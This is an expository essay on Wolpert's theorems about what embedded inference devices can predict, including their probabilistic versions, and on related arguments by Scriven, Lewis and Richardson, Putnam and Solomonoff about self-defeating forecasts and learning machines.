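1. "Is Y equal to 1?" amounts to "Are you answering yes?" The device always gets this right. If it says yes, it is answering yes, and if it says no, it isn't.
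2. "Is Y equal to −1?" amounts to "Are you answering no?" The correct answer is now the opposite of whatever the device says, or −Y(u). A setup x that guaranteed success would need Y(u) = −Y(u) in every history with that setup.
3. Neither 1 nor −1 equals its own negative, so there is no such setup.

This is the equation P = not-P from the box with two lights. In that example a machine reversed the predictor's answer, but here the reversal is built into the question, so nothing has to act against the predictor.

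Wolpert also restates the theorem as a question about the future. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and a demon inside it hears a question at nine and settles on an answer at eleven. Let V be the set of all possible states of the universe at eleven in which the demon's answer is yes, whatever the question was. Let V′ be the set of states that those in V evolve into by noon. At nine, someone asks the demon, "Will the universe be outside V′ at noon?"

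If the demon answers yes, the universe is in V at eleven and will be in V′ at noon, so the answer is wrong. If it answers no, the universe is outside V at eleven. Deterministic laws fix the past as well as the future, so a state outside V cannot turn into one inside V′. The universe will therefore be outside V′ at noon, so this answer is wrong too.

The demon still cannot answer correctly if it knows every law, the complete state of the universe at nine and the full list of states in V′, and has as long as it likes to calculate. According to Wolpert, even putting the correct answer into its program beforehand would not help. If the demon is going to say no, the correct answer is "yes", but if it is loaded with "yes" and then says yes, "yes" is no longer correct. Waiting until after the event does not help either. If the demon answers at one o'clock, one can trace the "yes" states back to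 noon and ask the same question about them. So no memory or observing instrument is infallible on every question either.

The demon might say nothing. We can then let Y be 1 in the histories where it says yes and −1 in all the others. If it stays silent, the universe is outside V′ at noon, and the demon has failed to say so.

Laplace might try to get around the theorem by building a second demon for the question that defeats the first, a third for the question that defeats the second, and so on, with an overseer to choose the right demon for each question. But the whole team still takes questions and gives answers, so it has a setup function and a conclusion function. This makes it a single inference device, which cannot infer its own final answer. A demon outside the team might be able to infer that answer, but if it joins, the team becomes a new device with a new conclusion that it cannot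 infer. Anyone who tries to repair the halting program H runs into the same difficulty.

### Every device has a blind spot, but not the same one

The theorem shows that every device has some quantity it cannot infer, but this does not imply that there is a quantity no device can infer. Another device may be able to infer what the first cannot, just as other people can see the back of your neck when you can't see it without help.

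Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* gets this order wrong when it reports that Wolpert proves "quantities exist that cannot be ascertained by any inference device" in the system. He proves nearly the opposite. If the histories in U can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, every quantity with at least three possible values has a device that weakly infers it.

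A device from Wolpert's 2007 proofs shows why. It has a separate setup for every history of the universe, so its setup fixes the entire history. It outputs "yes" in a single history, h, and "no" in all the others. For any quantity Γ with at least three values, the device can be asked, "Is Γ equal to γ?" Γ has at least two values other than γ, and at most one of them occurs in h, so another must occur in a different history. With the setup for that history, the device correctly outputs "no".

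The device is absurd because it never has to output "yes". For each question, someone can pick a setup that makes "no" the right answer. Yet this one device weakly infers every quantity that varies among the histories other than h, including yes-or-no quantities. The only quantity it does not weakly infer is its own conclusion, which is whether the history is h.

The first theorem therefore guarantees only one blind spot, and some devices have only one. The positive result shows only that, for every quantity with three or more values, some device can weakly infer it. We can learn almost nothing from it about what a real predictor can find out, because no real instrument has a setup that fixes the whole history of the universe.

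### Two demons

Since one device may be able to infer what another cannot, Wolpert next asks what happens when two devices try to infer each other. One device infers another if it infers the other's conclusion. He calls two devices distinguishable if any setup x₁ of one can occur together with any setup x₂ of the other, meaning that some history u in U has X₁(u) = x₁ and X₂(u) = x₂. For example, two forecasters in separate rooms are distinguishable if each is free to consider any question.

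The second demon theorem is that no two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other. Suppose that Alice and Bob could.

1. Bob infers Alice, so he has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Alice answering yes?" In every history with that setup, Y_Bob = Y_Alice.
2. Alice infers Bob, so she has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Bob answering no?" In every history with that setup, Y_Alice = −Y_Bob.
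3. Alice and Bob are distinguishable, so both setups occur together in some history. In that history, Y_Bob = Y_Alice = −Y_Bob, which is impossible.

With this pair of questions, Bob is right if the two answers match, and Alice is right if they differ. So exactly one of them is right, whatever they say. Neither is asked about their own answer, but together the two questions guarantee a wrong answer, as did the single question that the demon could not answer correctly.

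Another of Wolpert's examples illustrates the theorem with a rectangular grid that has a purple and a yellow particle at every crossing, each pointing up or down. The purple device's setup is a choice of row, and its conclusion is the direction of the purple particle. The yellow device's setup is a choice of column, and its conclusion is the direction of the yellow particle. To infer the yellow device, the purple device needs one row in which the two particles agree at every crossing and another in which they disagree at every crossing. To infer the purple device, the yellow device needs a column of each kind. The two devices can't both infer each other, whatever the size of the grid or the arrangement of the particles, because a column in which the particles always agree would have to cross the row in which they always disagree.

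The theorem fails if the devices are not distinguishable. Suppose Alice and Bob are always asked the same question about each other, either whether the other is answering yes or whether the other is answering no. Both are right in the first case if their answers agree, and in the second if their answers differ. They can do this, and so can infer each other, because they are never asked different questions, which would require their answers to both agree and differ.

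Three devices can infer each other in a circle, with Alice inferring Bob, Bob inferring Carol and Carol inferring Alice. Each is asked either "Is the next device answering yes?" or "Is the next device answering no?" All three can be right whenever the number of "no" questions is even. If that number is always even, any two devices can still be asked any combination of questions, so every two are distinguishable, but those two questions determine the third. Wolpert proves that no circle of any length is possible if every combination of setups can occur.

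Therefore, in any set of distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the others. By the first theorem, every device fails to infer at least one quantity. But if Alice can infer Bob, and their answers do not always match or always differ, Bob fails to infer at least three separate yes-or-no quantities. Wolpert jokingly calls one version of these results a "monotheism theorem". He told the mathematics magazine Plus that there cannot be two gods who both observe everything perfectly, or even two who both have perfect memory.

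The argument with two devices came first. In *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* (2001), Wolpert proved that nobody can build a computer that takes the state of any outside system, including another computer of the same kind, and always correctly predicts its future before it happens. To avoid assuming that a computer could refer to itself, he assumed that the universe contained at least two of them. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* adds that one of the two may be the whole universe outside the other. Wolpert describes the result as showing that no computer can be sure of processing information faster than the universe does. The proof also holds for an infinitely fast computer with unlimited time, so the limit does not depend on the computer's speed.

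### Strong inference

Weak inference concerns one quantity at a time, but a device that emulates another computer must be able to find that computer's output for any input. Wolpert calls this strong inference. Device 1 strongly infers device 2 if, for every setup x₂ of device 2 and each of the two questions about device 2's answer, device 1 has a setup that forces device 2 into x₂ and guarantees that device 1 answers the question correctly. Strong inference is modeled on the universal Turing machine, which can run the program of any other Turing machine.

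A simulator does not usually interfere with what it simulates, but Wolpert argues that it can still meet the condition about forcing if we count more as part of the device. Suppose one computer can tell what a weather computer will conclude from any measurements the weather computer is given. If those measurements count as part of the first computer's setup, then that setup also fixes the weather computer's setup.

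No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. Suppose that Alice and Bob could.

1. Take any setup p of Alice's. Since Bob strongly infers Alice, he has a setup q that forces her into p and guarantees a correct answer to "Is Alice answering no?" Whenever Bob has setup q, their answers differ.
2. Since Alice strongly infers Bob, she has a setup r that forces him into q and guarantees a correct answer to "Is Bob answering yes?" Whenever Alice has setup r, their answers agree.
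3. Give Alice setup r. Bob then has setup q, so their answers must both agree and differ.

Distinguishability was needed before to ensure that the two conflicting setups could occur together. Strong inference makes that assumption unnecessary, because one device can force the other into the conflicting setup.

Strong inference is also transitive, meaning that if Alice strongly infers Bob and Bob strongly infers Carol, then Alice strongly infers Carol. A circle of strong inference is therefore impossible, whatever its length. For every device, there is another that it cannot strongly infer. If each of a device's setups is compatible with at least three histories, one can also define another device that strongly infers it.

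Every device also fails at one kind of strong inference. Wolpert extends strong inference from devices to any pair of quantities, S and T. For every value of S and every question about T, the device must have a setup that forces S to take that value and guarantees a correct answer about T. Suppose S and T are both the complete history of the universe. To answer questions about a history s, the device first has to make s the actual history. In s, it must then answer yes to "Is the history s?" and no to "Is the history t?", where t is a different history. But s contains only one answer from the device, so no device can strongly infer this pair. The result follows from the definition, which requires two different answers in a single history, so it doesn't reveal anything especially deep about the universe.

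### When the device knows its question

Wolpert adds a third function, Q, which gives the question that the device takes itself to be answering. This addresses the suspicion that the results hold only for devices that do not understand what they are doing. He calls a device with all three functions "self-aware", though he does not mean that it is conscious.

He proves a limit for these devices by counting. Suppose Alice can consider n different questions and answer yes or no to each, which gives 2n combinations of question and answer. To ask about every combination, such as "Is Alice considering question 5 and answering no?", Bob needs at least 2n questions of his own. To ask the same about Bob, Alice needs at least twice as many questions as he has, which is at least 4n, but she has only n. So unless they have infinitely many questions, at least one of them cannot even ask every such question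 about the other, let alone answer them all. In the same way, a device with n questions would need 2n to ask everything about itself.

This argument does not reverse any answers, so it resembles Popper's arguments about a predictor's limited capacity more than his argument from Gödel. It is also easier to escape, since a device with infinitely many questions can avoid it.

Wolpert also considers whether one device can check another. For any device, he constructs a second one whose answers the first cannot correctly assess. The second device always copies the first one's answer, but its question is always one whose correct answer is no, so it is right exactly when the first device answers no. When the first device is asked whether the second is right, answering yes makes the second wrong and answering no makes it right, so the first device is mistaken either way. As with the first theorem,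 this happens because the fact in question depends on the answer. A third device might easily check the second.

### What the theorems assume

None of this depends on chaos, quantum uncertainty or the speed of light. The results hold even in a finite, classical universe where signals can travel at any speed and the device can compute things that no Turing machine can. Determinism is also optional, because U is only the set of histories that the laws allow, which may include several that begin in the same way. The retelling with V′ needs determinism to connect the demon's answer with the state of the universe at noon, but the proof with Y does not.

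The assumptions that do matter are easy to miss because they are in the definitions. The device's answers must be part of the histories it answers questions about, which makes it an embedded predictor. If the device were outside the universe, Y would not be a function of u and could not be a target. The questions must also include ones about the device's own answer or, in the second theorem, about the answer of another device that can infer the first. A predictor that only has to forecast eclipses can avoid both theorems.

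Finally, the device must be certain to be right. Wolpert treats probabilities separately, and some of the restrictions then change a great deal.

### Are the theorems trivial?

Wolpert describes the proofs of the demon theorems as "almost trivial". In his 2007 paper he compares many of his proofs to the paradox of the Cretan who says that all Cretans are liars, and to Cantor's diagonal method. He argues that the interest lies in what the definitions imply about knowledge, and that the mathematics is only a means of showing this.

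Scott Aaronson was not impressed by the conclusion either. He told Scientific American that it had always seemed "pretty obvious" to him that being part of the universe limits your predictions about it, and he doubted that Laplace would have disagreed. But he said it is often useful to write out all the assumptions behind an idea and work through the consequences.

Wolpert's first theorem can fairly be called unsurprising to anyone who knows the liar paradox, since it shows that no device can correctly answer "Are you answering no?" The example of a device that always says no shows that the theorem may rule out a correct answer to this question and no other. Wolpert writes that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense", and the limitation is large, because Laplace never placed his intelligence inside the universe.

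The second theorem deserves more credit. It is no harder to prove, but it limits a kind of prediction that might really matter, predicting what another predictor will conclude. It also identifies a condition, distinguishability, that decides whether mutual prediction is possible. It would be hard to guess from the liar paradox alone that three devices could infer each other in a circle. But the theorem does not establish which of the two predictors will fail, or that the failure will involve anything except their answers.

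Writing out the definitions also helps to separate sound arguments from unsound ones. Wolpert objects to MacKay's claim that a forecast about a person cannot allow for the effect of that person learning it. The claim is false in general, since engineers routinely design controllers that allow for the effects of their own actions. Wolpert's own theorem avoids this mistake because it concerns one particular question for which no such allowance is possible. He also finds that some statements in Popper's argument about self-prediction have no formal meaning.

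In a commentary in *Nature* in October 2008, the physicist P.-M. Binder drew a much larger conclusion from two of Wolpert's results, arguing that together they mean there can be at best a "theory of almost everything". *A theory of "almost" everything is the best we can do?*, a blog post from that year, quotes the main passage. The first result is that for any device that can strongly infer others, there is another device that it cannot strongly infer. Binder concludes from this that part of "knowledge space" is closed to any given machine. The second is that no two devices can strongly infer each other, from which he concludes that at most one machine, at one instant, can infer all the others.

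This does not follow if "theory of everything" has its usual meaning in physics, a complete set of fundamental laws. In Wolpert's framework, the laws determine which histories belong to U, and a device can hold a complete description of U and still be unable to predict correctly whether its own answer will be no. If U includes histories with different laws, then which laws hold is another quantity, and the positive result for weak inference applies to it as long as there are at least three possibilities. So the theorems do not prevent physicists from finding the final laws, but they do rule out a single device, in the same universe, that is certain to answer every question about what happens under those laws.

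### Two papers from 2026

Recent work has extended Wolpert's results mainly by giving up some of their generality. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) applies the idea to the electronics that run quantum computers, where software may have to predict what a control procedure will do. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can always be written so that it has access to its own text. A control procedure can therefore include the predictor and defy its forecast. The paper proves that no prediction method is correct for every procedure in a class that allows this kind of self-reference. This limit comes from the computation and does not depend on quantum uncertainty. Unlike Wolpert's first theorem, the proof relies on an opponent that defies the forecast, as the halting proof does, but it also shows how such an opponent could arise in a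 machine that people might build.

In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) ask what an observer made of ordinary matter could learn about other objects. They model a simple deterministic universe of classical particles, each with a position and a momentum. The observer is a group of these particles, and part of its state serves as its record. It learns about an object only through interactions that correlate its record with the object's state. In one example, the observer can read from its record the object's position before the interaction and its momentum afterwards.

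An observer that starts with only partial information about the state of its measuring equipment can learn at most half of an object's variables, even if its record includes its own complete state. This limit resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although the model contains nothing quantum. The limits are more severe for predicting an object's future than for working out its past. If repeating a measurement must give the same result, some limit remains even for an observer with full access to its own state.

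Gonda and colleagues contrast their limits with Wolpert's, which hold under any laws of physics. Their own limits depend on which interactions the model's laws allow, so they might not hold in a universe with different laws. But they restrict what an observer can know about the position and momentum of an ordinary particle, which Wolpert's theorems would allow an observer to know exactly.

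## Do the theorems still hold if the predictor only has to be right most of the time?

In Wolpert's exact theorems, a forecaster succeeds only if it is certain to be right, so one that is right 999 times in 1,000 fails, as does one that guesses. If the forecaster only has to be right with high probability, the first demon theorem still holds in full, but very little of the second does.

### Covariance accuracy

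To study imperfect predictors, Wolpert adds a probability distribution P over the possible histories of the universe and scores each device by what he calls its covariance accuracy.

A device's answer Y and the correct answer are each 1 for yes and −1 for no. Their product is 1 if the device is right and −1 if it is wrong. The expected value of this product is therefore the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong, so a device that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8. The calculation for a quantity Γ with n possible values has three steps.

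1. Take one of the n questions "Is Γ equal to γ?" and work out the expected product for each of the device's setups, counting only histories with that setup.
2. Keep the score of the best setup.
3. Do the same for the other questions, and average the n results.

In symbols, with δ_γ(Γ) as the correct answer to the question about γ,

accuracy = (1/n) · Σ_γ max_x E[Y · δ_γ(Γ) | X = x].

On a single question, a setup scores 1 if the device is always right, 0 if it does only as well as a coin flip, and −1 if it is always wrong. If every history has a probability above zero, a device's overall accuracy is 1 only if it weakly infers Γ, so the exact definition corresponds to the highest score.

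A device can score highly without any information about Γ. Suppose Γ has ten equally likely values and the device has a setup with which it always answers no. That answer is right nine times in ten for each question, so the device scores at least 0.8. Wolpert mentions a stricter alternative that uses the score on the worst question instead of the average over all questions.

Wolpert rejects another obvious candidate, mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. A device that always answered a yes-or-no question wrongly would get the maximum score for mutual information, because anyone who knew this could reverse its answer. But he points out that its chance of answering correctly would still be zero. In the calculation above, "yes" always means yes, so the device scores −1 on the question.

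### A device's accuracy about its own answer

In the first demon theorem, the target is the device's own conclusion, Y.

On "Are you answering yes?", the product is Y · Y, which is 1 in every history, so every setup scores 1.

For the question "Are you answering no?", the product is Y · (−Y), which is −1 in every history, so every setup, even the best, scores −1.

The average is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Both products are constant, so no choice of probabilities changes the average. This holds for a device that answers yes half the time and for one that answers yes in 99% of histories, although anyone else could easily predict the second device. Tossing a coin to choose the answer does not help, because the coin determines both the answer and the truth about the answer.

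This device scores 0 because it is always right about one question and always wrong about the other, although a score of 0 usually suggests guesswork. Zero is the lowest possible score for any yes-or-no quantity, because the two questions about it are opposites. A setup that scores −0.3 on one scores 0.3 on the other, so the two best scores can never add up to less than zero. On the stricter measure, which counts only the worst question, every device scores −1 about its own answer.

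The first theorem therefore still holds in full when the predictor only has to be right most of the time. But the predictor fails less often if the link between its answer and the truth is unreliable. If the box with two lights jams one time in ten and flashes the predicted colour instead of the other one, a predictor that has to enter its forecast will be right 10% of the time.

### Two devices that nearly always predict each other

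The second theorem fares very differently. Wolpert writes that probability makes it only "barely true", and he shows this with an example.

Alice and Bob each have two setups, one for the question "Is the other device answering yes?" and one for "Is the other device answering no?" Each device has two setups and two possible answers, so the pair has sixteen combinations. Wolpert gives two of them probability a, six of them probability b and the remaining eight probability 0. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a = (1 − 6b)/2, where b can be any number between 0 and 1/6.

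The sixteen states fall into four groups, one for each pair of questions. The third column gives the probabilities for b = 0.01, which makes a = 0.47.

| Alice's question | Bob's question | Probability | Their answers | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes?" | "yes?" | 2a = 0.94 | agree | both |
| "yes?" | "no?" | 2b = 0.02 | differ | Bob |
| "no?" | "yes?" | 2b = 0.02 | differ | Alice |
| "no?" | "no?" | 2b = 0.02 | differ | both |

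When Alice has the "no?" question, she is always right and scores 1. When she has the "yes?" question, she is right with probability a/(a + b) and wrong with probability b/(a + b), so she scores (a − b)/(a + b). Her accuracy is the average of the two scores, which is a/(a + b). Bob's is the same, because the table is symmetric between them. With b = 0.01, each device has an accuracy of about 0.98, and a smaller b brings both as close to 1 as we like. The stricter measure, which takes the worse of the two scores, is still about 0.96.

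All four pairs of questions can occur, so the devices are distinguishable and the exact theorem applies. Its effect appears in the two middle rows of the table, where the questions conflict, so exactly one device is wrong. Those rows have a combined probability of only 0.04, and both devices are right in the other 96% of histories.

In any history where two such devices have conflicting questions, exactly one of them makes an error, so their error rates must add up to at least the probability of a conflict. The exact theorem needs only one possible history with a conflict, however improbable.

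Conflicts can be rare even if both questions are common. Suppose Alice and Bob both get the "yes?" question half the time and both get the "no?" question the other half. It is physically possible for them to get different questions, but the probability is 0. The devices are still distinguishable, yet each can have an accuracy of exactly 1.

Another exact result fails more severely. If Alice strongly infers Bob, and Bob weakly infers some quantity, then Alice weakly infers it too, because she can emulate him. Wolpert constructs a universe of ten histories in which Alice emulates Bob perfectly and Bob's accuracy about a yes-or-no quantity is as close to 1 as one likes, but Alice's is 0. Bob's accuracy is high because of two very common histories. In the other eight, which are rare, he is right only half the time, and Alice's setups for emulating him occur only in those eight. In the common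 histories she has a different setup, with which she does no better than chance.

### When the questions are independent

Wolpert recovers a limit on mutual prediction by requiring the two setups to be statistically independent as well as distinguishable, so that Alice's question gives no information about Bob's. The sixteen-state example does not meet this condition, because with b = 0.01, Bob has the "no?" question in 4% of all histories but in half of those where Alice has it.

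Call each device's two setups −1 and 1. Let α be the probability that Alice has setup −1, and β the probability that Bob does. Four more numbers give the chance that their answers agree:

- z₁ if both have setup −1;
- z₂ if Alice has −1 and Bob has 1;
- z₃ if Alice has 1 and Bob has −1;
- z₄ if both have setup 1.

The two questions about a yes-or-no answer are opposites, so Alice does well only if one of her setups makes agreement likely and the other makes it unlikely. Her accuracy ε₁ works out as the difference between those two chances of agreement. Because the setups are independent, averaging over Bob's setups gives

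ε₁ = |[βz₁ + (1 − β)z₂] − [βz₃ + (1 − β)z₄]| = |m + βk|,

where m = z₂ − z₄ and k = z₁ + z₄ − z₂ − z₃. The same calculation for Bob gives

ε₂ = |[αz₁ + (1 − α)z₃] − [αz₂ + (1 − α)z₄]| = |n + αk|,

where n = z₃ − z₄. The product of their accuracies therefore cannot exceed the largest value of

|(m + βk)(n + αk)|,

which Wolpert finds by letting each z be 0 or 1.

If each setup is equally likely, α = β = ½, and the expression becomes |(z₁ − z₄)² − (z₂ − z₃)²|/4. Each squared difference lies between 0 and 1, so the product of the accuracies is at most 1/4. The devices can reach this limit if z₁ = 1 and the other three are 0. Each then has an accuracy of ½, because it is always right about one question and right half the time about the other.

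The number follows from the rule about conflicts. Two independent fair choices conflict half the time, so the two devices' error rates must add up to at least ½. If the devices are wrong equally often, each is wrong at least a quarter of the time, so its accuracy (the fraction right minus the fraction wrong) is at most 0.75 − 0.25 = ½. If Alice is always right, Bob must be wrong at least half the time, so his accuracy is at most 0.

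Independence brings back the "strong restrictions" Wolpert claims only if the questions are also reasonably balanced. Suppose each device has setup −1 only 4% of the time, so α = β = 0.04. Let their answers agree when both have setup 1 and differ otherwise, as in the sixteen-state example. Then z₄ = 1 and the other three are 0, which makes k = 1 and m = n = −1. Each factor is −1 + 0.04 = −0.96, and the product is about 0.92.

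Trying all sixteen combinations of 0s and 1s shows that no other does better. In general, the limit is the probability of Alice's more common setup multiplied by the probability of Bob's. It is 0.25 when both devices split their time evenly, 0.81 when each has its rarer setup 10% of the time, and 0.98 when that falls to 1%. Independence prevents the devices from coordinating their questions, but conflicts between them can still be rare.

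### The resemblance to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle

Heisenberg's principle also limits a product. In the exact form that Earle Kennard proved in 1927, it is

Δp · Δq ≥ ħ/2,

where Δp and Δq are the standard deviations of a particle's momentum and position, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If one spread is very small, the other must be large. Wolpert's limit involves a similar trade-off, since with independent and evenly balanced questions, one device can approach perfect accuracy only if the other's accuracy approaches zero.

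Ananthaswamy (2015), in *Inferring the Limits on Reality*, suggested that such restrictions on knowledge might explain where quantum uncertainty comes from. Wolpert had a $50,000 grant to find out whether the connection could be made tighter. In his 2017 paper, he still found the similarity intriguing but acknowledged that his framework has no measure of distance or time. Without these, nobody can state a version of Heisenberg's principle in it.

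Kennard's formula puts a lower limit on the product of the spreads in a particle's position and momentum, while Wolpert's puts an upper limit on how accurately two devices answer questions about each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Uncertainty Principle* (2001), Kennard's inequality is a theorem of quantum mechanics and presupposes that the order in which position and momentum are multiplied matters. Wolpert's proof uses only ordinary probability and works in a classical universe. His limit also rises towards 1 as the conflicting questions become rare, whereas no way of preparing a particle can bring Δp · Δq below ħ/2.

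The two limits are therefore alike only in form, and there is no reason yet to think they have a common cause. The classical model by Gonda and colleagues comes closer, because it at least concerns position and momentum.

### "Cannot be guaranteed" and "often wrong"

According to Wolpert, the second theorem shows that two devices, each free to take on any question, cannot predict each other with "guaranteed complete accuracy". One possible history with a wrong answer is enough to break that guarantee. The exact theorems don't specify a probability distribution, so they don't determine how often such histories occur.

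Likewise, no program can solve the halting problem for every case, but Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that a simple program solves it for almost every Turing machine of a common type. These machines have a tape with a left-hand end, and a machine that runs off this end stops without officially halting. The program runs a machine with n internal states for at most n steps and checks whether it has halted or fallen off. A typical machine moves left and right like a random walk at first, and as n grows, the share of machines that fall off before repeating a state approaches 100%.

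This success has little to do with insight into difficult programs, and the proof does not work for machines whose tape is endless in both directions. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, reported that the question was still open for those machines. They added that one can easily imagine a programming language in which most programs stop or run for ever for trivial reasons. A claim that a method works in most cases therefore means little unless it specifies how to count the cases, and the same is true of a predictor's error rate.

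Predictors that model each other can do very well when judged on the probabilities they assign. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealised agents that predict their own actions as well as everything around them. Each agent starts with many hypotheses about the universe, including itself, and updates their probabilities as it learns. If the true universe is among these hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities, even when other agents are predicting its actions in return.

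That condition is hard to meet, since each agent's hypotheses must cover other agents whose hypotheses are equally rich. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with a special mathematical construction, so their result shows that consistent mutual prediction is possible in principle, but not that existing systems achieve it. The result does not contradict the second demon theorem, because having correct probabilities is different from having a guaranteed yes or no answer to every question. They also point out that agents with a common origin, such as copies of one AI model, can predict each other more easily because they tend to behave alike in similar situations.

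The theorems do imply a high error rate if someone picks the questions to cause errors. A person who keeps asking a device "Are you answering no?" will get a wrong answer every time. If that person always gives Alice and Bob conflicting questions, at least one of them will be wrong each time, so one of the two must be wrong at least half the time.

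## Can a predictor be defeated if it keeps its forecasts secret?

A target can falsify a secret forecast if it can work the forecast out for itself. That takes a lot of computing, whereas the box with two lights only has to read the prediction and do the opposite. Whether the target succeeds depends on how much computing power and time each side has. This also holds when the predictor learns from data.

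### Scriven's argument

The philosopher Michael Scriven noticed that people can infer a forecast that nobody has announced. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), he gives the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The driver can tell that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong. Even without such a hint, Scriven argued, someone who only suspects that a predictor is at work can collect the same data, draw the same conclusion and do something else.

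His proof concerns a person who chooses among n options and could take any of them. Surprising the predictor is worth more to her than the difference between her best and worst options. She also knows all the predictor's data and has time to calculate everything it implies about her choice.

Suppose the data imply a true prediction that she will take option m. She can derive the same prediction, so she knows that the predictor expects m, and she takes another option. The prediction is then false, which contradicts the assumption. Scriven concludes that the data imply either a false prediction or none at all, so the predictor has no true prediction to keep secret.

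Someone trying to defeat the predictor could also draw lots among her n options, which would leave the predictor with one chance in n of being right. If she worked out the forecast and chose something else, that chance would fall to zero. The advantage over drawing lots is greatest when there are only two options.

Since a computer could do the same, Scriven infers that either determinism is false or it does not make every system predictable. He compares the result to Gödel's theorem because new knowledge about the person allows new predictions, but once she has that knowledge too, she can defeat those predictions as well.

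One step of the proof is wrong. Rummens and Cuypers object that Scriven confuses what the data imply with what someone manages to derive from them. In a deterministic world, a complete description of both parties implies her choice, even if the predictor cannot derive it in time.

### Can both sides finish?

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson found a hidden premise in Scriven's argument. The predictor's failure is interesting only if it had enough computing power to finish its calculation, since otherwise a better predictor might have succeeded. The target, which they call the "avoider", must also finish its calculation, or it will not know which prediction to defy. But the more one side calculates, the more the other has to calculate to keep track of it. Scriven assumes that both can have enough computing power at once, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason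 to believe this.

A simple race supports them. Let p be the number of steps the predictor can take before it must commit itself, and a the number the avoider can take before it must act. Suppose each machine needs ten of its own steps to simulate one step of the other, and neither has a shortcut. To finish, the predictor needs

p ≥ 10a,

and the avoider needs

a ≥ 10p.

If both finished, p would have to be at least 100p, which is impossible. An avoider with a million steps has three possible results.

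| Predictor's steps | Who finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or fewer | the avoider | the forecast is wrong |
| between 100,000 and 10 million | neither | one guess against another |
| 10 million or more | the predictor | the forecast is right |

In the last case, the avoider runs out of time after simulating only the first 100,000 of the predictor's steps. It then has to choose in some other way, and the predictor's simulation includes that choice.

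The conflict would remain even if simulation were so efficient that each machine needed only one step to simulate one step of the other. The predictor would need at least as many steps as the avoider, but the avoider would need more steps than the predictor because it takes an extra step to reverse the forecast.

The statistician I. J. Good published a short paper on this in 1971, "Free Will and Speed of Computation". Rummens and Cuypers list him with Lewis and Richardson among those who thought speed of calculation was decisive. Deadlines also matter. If the two machines start together and run equally fast, but the predictor must commit to a forecast after one hour and the avoider can wait for ten, the avoider can take the ten steps it needs for each step the predictor takes.

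Lewis and Richardson think the premise is easy to miss because "both can do enough" has two meanings. It can mean that for any avoider there could be a predictor with enough computing power to predict it, and that for any predictor there could be an avoider with enough to escape it. It can also mean that a predictor and an avoider could both have enough against each other, which doesn't follow from the first meaning.

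Scriven might reply that the avoider has no deadline and can calculate until it has the forecast. But if the predictor has no deadline either, each would wait for the other to finish and neither would ever stop. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

Their objection leaves Scriven with a weaker result, which they accept. For every predictor, there is some possible avoider that it cannot predict. Rummens and Cuypers say this is enough to show that no embedded predictor can foretell everything, but that follows only if a sufficiently powerful avoider can exist in the same universe. The argument does not apply to a predictor with far more computing power than anything else in its universe, although a simple device that received the predictor's forecast could still make it false.

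The avoider also needs to know the predictor's data and method. Rummens and Cuypers add that the avoider can get this information only if the two have interacted, directly or through intermediaries. Scriven accepts that a predictor with secret data, or a skill that nobody can explain, may succeed while the secret lasts.

### A sequence that defeats a learning machine

A predictor may start with no information about its target and learn from the target's past behaviour. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument to show that no such predictor can learn every pattern. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to give formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam took Carnap's goal to be designing a universal learning machine. Such a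 machine would have to run on a computer and eventually recognise every pattern that a computer could generate.

Take any computable predictor that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability that the next bit will be 1. An adversary can build a sequence against it one bit at a time:

1. Run the predictor on all the bits so far.
2. If it gives 1 a probability above ½, make the next bit 0. Otherwise, make it 1.
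3. Add this bit to the sequence and repeat.

Laplace's own rule of succession is a good example of a predictor that can be defeated. After k ones in n bits, it assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1.

| Bits so far | Forecast for 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |

The result is 101010..., an obvious pattern that Laplace's rule misses because it counts the ones and ignores their order. A predictor that checked for alternation would learn this sequence, but the same procedure would produce a different one that defeats it. The new sequence is also computable, since we can generate it by running the predictor and comparing each forecast with ½. The predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above ½, so it never learns the pattern.

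Putnam thought ordinary science could do better than Carnap's method. A scientist can use the first hypothesis anyone has proposed that fits all the data so far. If the true hypothesis is computable and somebody proposes it, the scientist will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg replies that this describes a type of method, and that any specific method of that type has the same weakness as Carnap's. This is because once a computable rule decides which hypotheses to propose and in what order, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's adversary can run it.

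### Averaging over every program

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal predictor that seems to avoid the problem. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) starts with a simple version, which averages the forecasts of all computable predictors. Each predictor has a positive starting weight, and the average gives more weight to those that have done well so far. The penalty for each forecast is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that came. The average's total penalty can exceed that of a predictor with starting weight w by at most −log₂ w, however long the sequence is. If a predictor starts with a weight of 1/1,000, the average will never be more than about 10 bits behind it.

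This average learns every computable sequence, including the ones that defeat its members, but no computer can calculate it. Calculating it would require a list of exactly those programs that always produce a forecast, and no program can generate such a list.

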